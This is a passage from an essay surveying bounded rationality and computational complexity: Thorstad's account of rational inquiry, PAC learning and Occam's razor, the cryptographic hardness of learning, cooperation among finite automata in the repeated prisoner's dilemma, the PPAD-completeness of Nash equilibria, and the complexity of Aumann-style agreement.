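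Thorstad answers that we should hold fixed a person's *cognitive architecture*, the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of her working memory but not the beliefs she currently has in mind. On this view, she has no excuse for using an unreliable rule of thumb, because her architecture also allows her to use reliable ones. She has no excuse for overconfidence either, because she could have reasoned her way to a more accurate opinion of herself. Thorstad compares this with physical action, where we hold a person's size and strength fixed when we ask whether she ought to lift something.

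The proposal sorts most of Carr's cases plausibly, and it doesn't depend on anyone's convenience. But if psychologists discovered that some form of overconfidence was built into the architecture of every human mind, we would have to stop counting it against people's rationality, even though it would lead to as many false beliefs as before.

### Thorstad's defence and its critics

Thorstad uses this account to defend reasoning that other philosophers regard as defective. People often estimate a quantity by starting from some figure and adjusting it, and they tend to adjust too little. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Inquiry Under Bounds* that this is often a sensible way to trade accuracy against effort. He also defends many of the choices people make in Wason's card task as reasonable ways of gathering evidence about how vowels and even numbers go together. A simple rule may be rational because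 it saves effort or because we can't carry out the alternative. Sometimes it also predicts better than a complicated rule, which can fit accidental patterns in the data. That advantage would remain even if thinking took no effort.

Thorstad follows Simon in asking how people should inquire before asking what they should believe. His conclusion is therefore compatible with more than one view of coherence. Someone's degrees of belief may be incoherent, and so fall short of an ideal like Smithies's, even though they came from the best inquiry she could have carried out. Thorstad is inclined to the stronger view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes our limits into account, but his defence of inquiry doesn't require it.

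Three philosophers respond to Thorstad's book in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. Alexandra Peláez objects to his claim that no specifically epistemic norms apply to inquiry, only the general norm of doing what is best overall. A man who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting his time but can still investigate it well or badly, depending on whether he uses reliable sources and weighs the evidence against it. Thorstad replies that an activity can have internal standards of this kind without those standards determining what it is rational to do. His position is coherent, but it uses "rational" more narrowly than many epistemologists want. We would normally call a careful investigator more rational than a careless one, even if both were wasting their time.

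Jeremy Shipley suggests that only evidence can be a reason for a belief, but that practical considerations can affect how much evidence is enough, so a physicist may take for granted what a philosopher would question. Thorstad accepts that this is consistent with his theory.

Z Quanbeck's objection comes closest to the problem of the intractable optimum. Thorstad holds that an inquiry is rational only if the person could do nothing better at the time. Someone who reads celebrity gossip could usually be finding out how to do more good, so she is irrational even if she reads it efficiently. By this standard most human inquiry is irrational, although Thorstad's theory was meant to vindicate ordinary reasoners. Quanbeck proposes recognising several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be epistemically rational even if the person had better things to do.

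Thorstad answers that this would only add to what people have to do. A purely epistemic kind of rationality might require him to copy the philosopher Derek Parfit, who read philosophy while brushing his teeth. He concedes that the best option is often very hard to identify, and notes that every maximising theory has this problem. But good options are often easy to find, and we could treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that a person who chooses one of them is fairly rational. It would then matter much less that finding the best way to inquire may be intractable. But we would no longer judge people by whether they reach an optimum, and we would have to decide how good is good enough, as Simon's seller does when she sets her price.

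## Learning from evidence in reasonable time

Simon's house seller doesn't know at first what buyers will pay, and has to judge it from the offers she gets. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic can't justify such inferences. Even if all 500 ravens we have seen were black, the next one could be white. Aaronson thinks complexity theory helps with the narrower questions of how many observations a learner needs before she can trust a rule that fits them, and how much work it takes to find such a rule.

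### How many examples are enough

People learn to recognise a table without anyone giving them a procedure for it. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out to study this kind of learning as precisely as Turing had studied calculation. In his model, now called *probably approximately correct learning* (PAC learning), the learner receives examples with the right yes-or-no label on each. Aaronson's illustration is a bank that knows which of its past borrowers defaulted and wants a rule for predicting which future ones will. In its basic form, the model makes two assumptions:

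1. Past and future cases are independent random draws from the same probability distribution, which the learner need not know.
2. The correct rule belongs to a set H of hypotheses that she chose in advance.

Suppose she will accept a rule that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases, and a chance of at most δ of ending up with a worse one. If |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm, then

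m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, *every* hypothesis in H that fits all m examples will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new cases. The proof is short:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases. It gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
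2. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is less than |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm), which equals δ when m has the value above.

Suppose the bank considers 2¹⁰⁰ rules and accepts a 5 per cent error rate and a 1 per cent chance of failure. The natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69.3 and that of 100 is about 4.6. Multiplying their sum by 20 gives about 1,480, so that many borrowers are enough to choose among more than 10³⁰ rules. Doubling the number of rules would require only about 14 more borrowers, and cutting the chance of failure to one in a million would require about 184 more.

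The 1 per cent is the chance of drawing a misleading sample. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, warns that such a guarantee holds before the examples arrive. Strictly, it doesn't give the probability that the rule the bank ends up with is good.

The formula is useless if H is infinite, but a similar one uses the *VC dimension* of H (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. Suppose each hypothesis picks out two ages and predicts that exactly the borrowers between them will default. For two borrowers of different ages, the hypotheses can produce all four possible labellings. For three, no hypothesis picks out the youngest and the oldest but not the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is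 enough for every distribution.

### Finding a rule that fits

These results guarantee that a rule fitting the examples will probably predict well, but they don't show how to find such a rule. Valiant therefore counted a class of rules as learnable only if some method finds a good hypothesis in polynomial time.

Suppose a host with sixty possible guests thinks a dinner goes well exactly when it follows at least one of two recipes, such as "Anna and Boris come" and "Clara comes and Dora doesn't". A recipe can require, exclude or ignore each guest, so there are at most 3¹²⁰ pairs of recipes. With the bank's 5 per cent error rate and 1 per cent chance of failure, about 2,730 dinners are enough evidence. But Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that learning such a pair of recipes is NP-hard.

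It becomes easy if the host may state her conclusion in another form. Her two recipes, (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ ¬D), are equivalent to

(A ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬D) ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬D).

She can therefore list every bracket of at most two items, of which there are fewer than 7,300, and cross out each one that was false at some good dinner. The remaining brackets are her rule. This makes the computation feasible, but it takes more evidence. There are far more rules of this form, so by the formula she now needs about 100,000 dinners. At one dinner a night, that is 276 years instead of seven and a half.

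Some classes remain hard to learn whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved this by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In the RSA system, Alice multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, here 3. To send her the message 4, Bob cubes it, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. She worked out the exponent 7 from her two primes, which in practice have hundreds of digits.

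Eve, who is listening, can encrypt any message she likes, and each encryption gives her an example of the decryption rule, such as "31 becomes 4". If she could learn the rule from examples in polynomial time, she could read Bob's messages. Even predicting whether a message is an odd or even number with slightly better accuracy than a coin toss would be enough, because earlier work had shown how to recover the whole message from such predictions.

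Kearns and Valiant showed that some fairly simple kinds of rule can express decryption when the examples include some easily computed extra numbers. These include the formulas of propositional logic, *finite automata* (machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states), and shallow networks of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. No polynomial-time method can learn any of these classes, or even do slightly better than guessing, if at least one of three problems is intractable: breaking RSA, factoring certain products of two primes, or telling which numbers are squares in the arithmetic of remainders. Their intractability is an unproved conjecture about ordinary computers. A quantum computer could solve all three in polynomial time.

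Eve's case is a slightly odd example of learning from evidence, because the numbers Alice published already determine the decryption rule. *Pseudorandom functions*, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s, provide a cleaner example. Each family of these functions contains one function for each *seed*, a string of, say, 100 binary digits. Anyone who has the seed can compute the function quickly, but no polynomial-time method can tell its outputs from coin tosses without the seed.

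Suppose a learner knows the family but not the seed, and sees the function's outputs for some random inputs. If she could predict its outputs for new inputs, she could distinguish it from coin tosses, which nobody can predict. So she can't learn it. This argument assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. That assumption implies P ≠ NP and may be stronger. If P = NP, she could quickly find a seed that fits the outputs she has seen, because such a seed is easy to check.

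With 100-digit seeds there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, as in the bank's case, so 1,480 outputs are enough evidence. But if her best method is to try the seeds one by one, at a billion a second, trying them all will take her 40 trillion years.

### What the evidence supports

By the theorem, any seed that fits those 1,480 outputs very probably predicts at least 95 per cent of the others correctly. An ideal Bayesian would therefore predict the next output with confidence. The learner gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, and no feasible method would let her do noticeably better.

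This is awkward for the view that a person's evidence alone determines what it is rational for her to believe. Suppose a colleague has seen the same outputs and happens to try the right seed first. He finds that it matches all 1,480 outputs and confidently predicts the next one. They both seem rational, although they started with the same evidence. A defender could count the result of his calculation as new evidence. But then a person's evidence would depend on how much computing she has done, and the view would no longer separate evidence from computation.

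A better reply is that the outputs support the right seed whether or not anyone can find it, just as axioms entail a theorem no matter how long its proof is. On this view, the colleague discovered something they both already had good reason to believe. Feldman and Conee made a similar claim about people who can't form the belief that their evidence supports.

The reply is right about what the evidence supports, but it separates that from what the learner should expect. She would be foolish to bet heavily on a 0 or on a 1, even though her evidence almost settles which is right. If "rational" describes how she should bet or how confident she should be, then whether she is rational depends on what she can compute as well as what she has seen.

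### Green and grue

The learner also has to choose her set of hypotheses. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about such choices. In Aaronson's version, something is *grue* if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and *bleen* if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. If we choose the simpler hypothesis, our choice can depend on the words we grew up with. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to describe green emeralds as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, and so would find "all emeralds are green" more complicated.

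Aaronson observes that this choice of vocabulary matters less as hypotheses get longer. A speaker of the other language can define "green" once and use the word from then on. If the definition takes 50 symbols, a hypothesis of 10,000 symbols becomes half a per cent longer. The definition doesn't affect whether the length of hypotheses grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect".

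It is different if one language can express things the other can't. A person with no concept of a differential equation could use Newton's mechanics only by looking up solutions in an enormous table. She might reasonably think his theory no simpler than Ptolemy's system, in which the planets move on circles upon circles.

Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the riddle, and his observation does little to resolve it. The hypotheses about emeralds are only a few words long, so 50 symbols are easily enough to determine which is shorter. The same problem arises for long hypotheses, since each has a grue-like twin that switches its predictions in 2030 and is only slightly longer. The learning theorem doesn't help us choose between the twins either, because it assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the cases we want to predict. Such a sample would include emeralds from after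 2030, which would refute one of the twins. All our emeralds come from before 2030, so Goodman's case violates the theorem's first assumption.

### Few hypotheses or simple ones

The formula requires fewer examples when H is smaller, and there can't be many simple hypotheses if "simple" means having a short description. For example, fewer than 2¹⁰¹ binary strings have at most 100 digits. In their 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that a method will predict well if it always finds a hypothesis that fits the examples and is short enough compared with them. Aaronson thinks such theorems come surprisingly close to justifying Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses.

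The philosopher Daniel Herrmann disagrees. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), he proved a very similar theorem that, on the same interpretation, would justify preferring *complex* hypotheses. The proof of the formula depends only on how many hypotheses there are, so if the bank picked 2¹⁰⁰ rules, each a million symbols long, it would still need only 1,480 borrowers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives another example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all possible programs and keeps only those whose number is prime. Most of these programs are long, but they are sparse enough for the same kind of guarantee to hold.

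Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that Herrmann's rival method isn't well defined, because there may be no most complex hypothesis to start from. They agree with him that the theorem doesn't make simple hypotheses more likely to be true. They think simplicity is useful because it has a lowest level, so a learner who knows nothing about the right rule can begin with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until the right one is included. They also report Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt's 1990 result that, for many classes of rule, an efficient learning method exists exactly when there is an efficient way to find a hypothesis much shorter than the list of examples.

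Sterkenburg defends a limited version of Occam's razor that applies to sets of hypotheses rather than to single hypotheses. A set with a lower VC dimension comes with a stronger guarantee that the learner will probably find nearly the best hypothesis in it, so she has a reason to choose the simplest set that her background knowledge allows. But the best hypothesis in the set may still be bad. If the set contains only one hypothesis, she is certain to find the best one, even if it is useless.

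In a second paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) considers a learner who ranks several sets in advance and adds a penalty for richness to each hypothesis's error rate. Suppose the penalty is the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples, leaving out constants and smaller terms. Suppose also that the best rule in a set of dimension 4 gets about 12 per cent of the examples wrong, and the best in a set of dimension 50 gets about 5 per cent wrong. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 18 and 27 per cent, so she chooses the simpler set. With 100,000, they are about 13 and 7 per cent, so she chooses the richer one.

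The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simplicity works only where the facts happen to suit it. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) lend this some support in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*. They found that a penalty for complexity improved a learner's guarantee when the right rule was in the simpler of two sets of rules, but weakened it when the rule was in the richer set. Sterkenburg answers that the penalty is a strategy and not a claim that the world is simple. If the combined sets have infinite VC dimension, a learner who simply picks the hypothesis that best fits the data loses the guarantee, even if the truth is complex.

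This justifies having *some* ranking and penalising richness accordingly, but not any particular ranking. A learner who put grue-like hypotheses in her first set would get a guarantee of the same form. Sterkenburg also leaves computing time out of his analysis, so his razor reduces the evidence a learner needs but not necessarily the computation.

### Cases unlike the sample

PAC learning assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. The assumption suits a student who prepares for an exam by working through last year's questions, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any observed before. The bank's rule could fail because of this assumption if all its past borrowers took out their loans during a boom and a recession followed.

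The philosopher Kevin Kelly has pointed out that using a rule can also change the cases it applies to. If the bank starts refusing people who have moved house recently, some applicants will stop mentioning that they have moved. Sterkenburg accepts that such cases fall outside the theory. He also notes that the assumption works as a kind of "uniformity of nature" principle. Hume argued that we can't justify such a principle from experience without reasoning in a circle, so the theorem starts from a premise he would have questioned.

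Aaronson calls finding a mathematical model of learning *explanations*, which would also cover new kinds of cases, an outstanding open problem. He mentions, as progress towards one, models in which the learner can run experiments and doesn't have to rely on random examples. Experiments sometimes make an intractable problem tractable. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can learn finite automata in polynomial time if it can ask about inputs it chooses and gets a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong. But Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, proved under the same cryptographic assumptions as Kearns and Valiant that choosing the inputs doesn't make it tractable to learn formulas or shallow threshold networks.

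## Rational choice among agents with limited computation

When applicants adapt to a bank's lending rule, the bank's best rule depends on how they adapt. Game theory studies such interdependent choices. Its central notion is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

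Players in Nash's theory can use any strategy, however much memory it takes, and his theorem provides no method for finding an equilibrium. Limits on memory or computing time can change what we should expect rational players to do.

### Counting to the last round

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would do better if both cooperated.

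Suppose two players play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and both know the number of rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect in that round. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. By this argument, called *backward induction*, each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating throughout. In experiments, however, people often cooperate.

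Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) explained how cooperation could be rational. His players still maximise their own points, but they are finite automata. Each state of an automaton fixes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

The strategy *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, which takes two states. If both machines play it, each gets 300 points. The only way to beat that score against tit for tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for 301. But as long as the opponent cooperates, a machine receives the same input every round, so it can distinguish round 100 from the others only by its own state. It therefore needs 100 states to defect for the first time in round 100. If a smaller machine defects, it must do so earlier, which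 leaves it with fewer than 300 points. Defecting once in round 50, for example, gets it 4 and then 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. So if both machines have at least two states and fewer than 100, tit for tat on both sides is an equilibrium.

Backward induction fails here at its first step because it assumes that a player who has cooperated for 99 rounds can switch to defection in the last, and neither machine can do this. The argument for defecting in round 99 relies on guaranteed defection in round 100, so it fails too.

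Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a machine with one state can defect every time. Neyman's result therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with rationality, but not that players with little memory will cooperate.

People can also count to 100, which takes only seven binary digits of memory. A stronger theorem in Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* partly answers this objection. If the number of rounds N is large enough, machines with as many as N³ states, or any other fixed power of N, still have an equilibrium with nearly full cooperation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein describes how it works in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021). The machines must begin with a long string of moves, "a password to heaven", and following it uses up the states they would need to identify the end of the game. Cooperation disappears only when memory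 grows exponentially with N. A machine with 2ᴺ states can play any strategy, because it can have a state for every possible history of its opponent's moves. For 100 rounds, that is about 10³⁰ states.

The passwords make this a poor explanation of why people cooperate. Halpern and Pass (2014) object in *Algorithmic Rationality* that the strategies are too complicated, and *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that these patterns break down under noise, such as an occasional mistaken move.

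### Paying for memory

Halpern and Pass deduct points from players for using memory, instead of limiting how much they can use. In their version, each machine receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit for tat needs no memory, but counting rounds needs some. Points also count for less in later rounds. With their payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 2 points. If each round is worth 90 per cent of the one before, that gain is worth about 0.00005 points after 100 rounds. If a player would lose more than this by keeping count, sticking to tit for tat is better.

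A preference for using less memory can protect cooperation if it discourages players from counting rounds, but it can undermine cooperation if it discourages them from keeping the ability to punish. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the game never ends, and players prefer the machine with fewer states when two earn the same average payoff. If both play tit for tat, neither ever uses the state that punishes defection, so either could drop it, leaving a machine that always cooperates and that the other player could exploit. Rubinstein gives a pair of machines that avoid this problem. Each defects in the first round, cooperates once it has seen the other defect too, and returns to its first state if the other defects again. Both machines use both of their states, so neither player can drop one.

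Halpern and Pass admit that suitable penalties for computation can make any computable strategy an equilibrium, so we need independent evidence about the penalties, as we do with resource-rational explanations of individual behaviour. Cooperation also has a simpler explanation, of a kind that the economist Roy Radner gave in 1980 for collusion between firms. Abandoning tit for tat in the last of 100 rounds raises a player's total from 300 to 301. If people ignore gains that small, they can cooperate however much memory they have.

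A game may have no equilibrium if computation lowers the players' payoffs. Suppose randomising in rock-paper-scissors takes more computation than making a fixed choice, and so lowers a player's payoff more. Whatever her opponent does, some fixed choice does at least as well against him as randomising and takes less computation, so neither player randomises. But two fixed choices are never an equilibrium, because at least one player could do better by switching. The players can still come close to an equilibrium if randomising lowers their payoffs only slightly, since neither then has much to gain by changing.

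### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Suppose two players have n strategies each and a complete table of the payoffs. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium in general four-player games is complete for a class called *PPAD*. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that two teams soon extended this result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two.

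NP-completeness is the wrong notion here because NP contains yes-or-no problems, and the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Finding one could still be hard, but it is probably not NP-hard. Suppose we could translate every propositional formula into a game, so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, the equilibrium would be a short certificate of that fact, and NP would equal coNP. (If the players want an equilibrium that gives each of them at least a certain payoff, there may not be one, and Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that deciding this is NP-hard.)

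*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of problems that must have solutions because of a particular combinatorial principle. The principle can be illustrated by a town of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. The streets form separate lines and loops, and any line that begins at a junction must end somewhere. The problem is to find an end, given a junction where a line begins.

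This would be easy with a map, but in PPAD the town has about 2ⁿ junctions, and we have only a fast program that names the neighbours of any junction we ask about. Following the street might take about 2ⁿ steps. PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to this one. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is among them, because a method that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 follows a path of this kind from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. The proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete uses the reverse reduction, which turns any such town into a game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that every equilibrium of this game in effect simulates, gate by gate, the circuits that describe the streets.

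A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore find the ends of all such lines. The conjecture that no fast method exists is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, because a proposed end is easy to check. But these problems could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

### Equilibria that nobody can find

Some computer scientists conclude that equilibrium is a poor prediction of what players will do. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

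1. Players reach an equilibrium only if some process finds it, whether they calculate it or adjust their strategies by trial and error.
2. A computer could simulate any such process at a reasonable cost.
3. If PPAD contains intractable problems, no feasible method finds an equilibrium in every game.
4. So in some games, players will not reach an equilibrium in any reasonable time.

Kamal Jain argued that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, neither can the market. This answers economists who say that players needn't calculate an equilibrium because experience will lead them to one. If experience reliably did so in every game, simulating it would be a fast way to compute equilibria.

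Advising players to play an equilibrium that nobody can find is also poor advice. Even a player who found her equilibrium strategy by luck would have no reason to play it unless she expected the others to play theirs.

Aaronson notes that in a standard model of markets, finding prices at which supply equals demand is also PPAD-complete. He accepts that one can doubt how often this hardness matters in practice. But he thinks anyone who cites the existence of equilibria in debates about free markets should treat the difficulty of finding them as relevant.

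One reply is that the games people play are small or have a special structure, so a worst-case theorem about ever larger games may not apply to them. If two players have ten strategies each, there are about a million combinations of strategies they might use, and linear programming can quickly check each combination for an equilibrium. With sixty strategies each, the number of combinations rises to about 10³⁶. Some large games are still easy to solve, including those in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The reply therefore works for many textbook examples, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that rational players reach an equilibrium in *every* game.

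Another reply is that players need only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. If we scale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/2 is easy to achieve. Anna picks any strategy, Boris plays his best reply to it, and Anna tosses a coin to choose between her first strategy and her best reply to his. By 2022, polynomial-time methods could guarantee an ε of about 1/3, which is still very loose. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4, or 1/4 after scaling. Mutual cooperation would therefore count as an approximate equilibrium, although defecting is always better.

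The problem becomes hard again if much more accuracy is required. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* reports that it is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n or another fixed power of 1/n. For a small but fixed ε, such as 0.01, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a method in 2003 whose running time is n raised to a power that grows like log n. This is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some fixed ε no method can do much better, if finding the end of a line takes nearly exponential time.

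Economists could also replace the Nash equilibrium with the *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow a shared signal, as drivers follow traffic lights, and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others obey. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time, even in games where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. If players repeat a game and shift towards the strategies they regret not having used, they will also approach correlated equilibria on average. This seems the best answer to the argument, though it doesn't defend the Nash equilibrium.

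### How much talk it takes to agree

Limits on communication do much less to explain why people disagree. In 1976 Aumann proved that two Bayesians who start with the same prior probabilities can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither person has seen the other's evidence. (*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that if this shared knowledge is only approximate, the two probabilities must still be within a certain distance of each other.)

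Two Bayesians could always agree by telling each other everything they know, but that might take a lifetime. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, writes that he had expected this to explain why honest, rational people disagree. He proved instead that they need surprisingly little conversation. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of a probability, each updating on what the other has just announced. To come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need at most

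1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. To agree within 1/4 with a probability of 3/4, for example, 64 messages are enough.

The proof follows the average square of their estimates:

1. When a Bayesian learns something, her estimate may rise or fall, but on average it stays where it was. The average of its *square* goes up. For example, if an estimate of 0.5 is equally likely to become 0.4 or 0.6, the average is still 0.5, but the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26.
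2. Suppose that after Bob has heard Alice's estimate and updated, the two still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ. His new estimate draws on everything hers conveyed, so its average square must exceed that of hers by more than δε². The same holds when he replies.
3. No estimate exceeds 1, so neither does its square. This can therefore happen fewer than 1/(δε²) times.

Conversations between such people would sound strange. For example, if Bob says there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice then says 90 per cent, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 per cent on average.

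The result for *computation* is weaker. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation so well that an observer couldn't tell them from perfect Bayesians. The number of steps doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals 262,144 in the example above, and he calls the procedure impractical. It also assumes that each agent can sample possible states of the world that fit her own evidence, and this part of Bayesian reasoning can be intractable even for one agent.

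In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems by requiring less than Bayesian reasoning. They consider a doctor and a predictive model that exchange predictions about a new patient every day. Each needs to be calibrated only in a limited sense. For instance, on the days when the doctor predicts 30 per cent and the model then predicts 40, the outcome should occur 40 per cent of the time. A simple algorithm can adjust any model to meet this condition approximately. If both parties meet it over enough days, their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Longer conversations also improve accuracy more.

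Agents can agree on a poor estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's theorem leaves open when the agreed estimate is roughly correct. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether exactly one landed heads. Each gives this a probability of 1/2, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, even though the two results together determine the answer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other only which action they think best. It proves that the value of the action they agree on can shrink exponentially as the decision requires more communication.

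People who talk for hours about politics or religion often end up no closer to agreement than when they began. A lack of time to talk can't explain this, so Aaronson attributes it to people starting with different priors. He observes that five-year-olds at Sunday school are, to some extent, acquiring their priors there, rather than using what their teacher tells them to update a shared prior over all possible religions.
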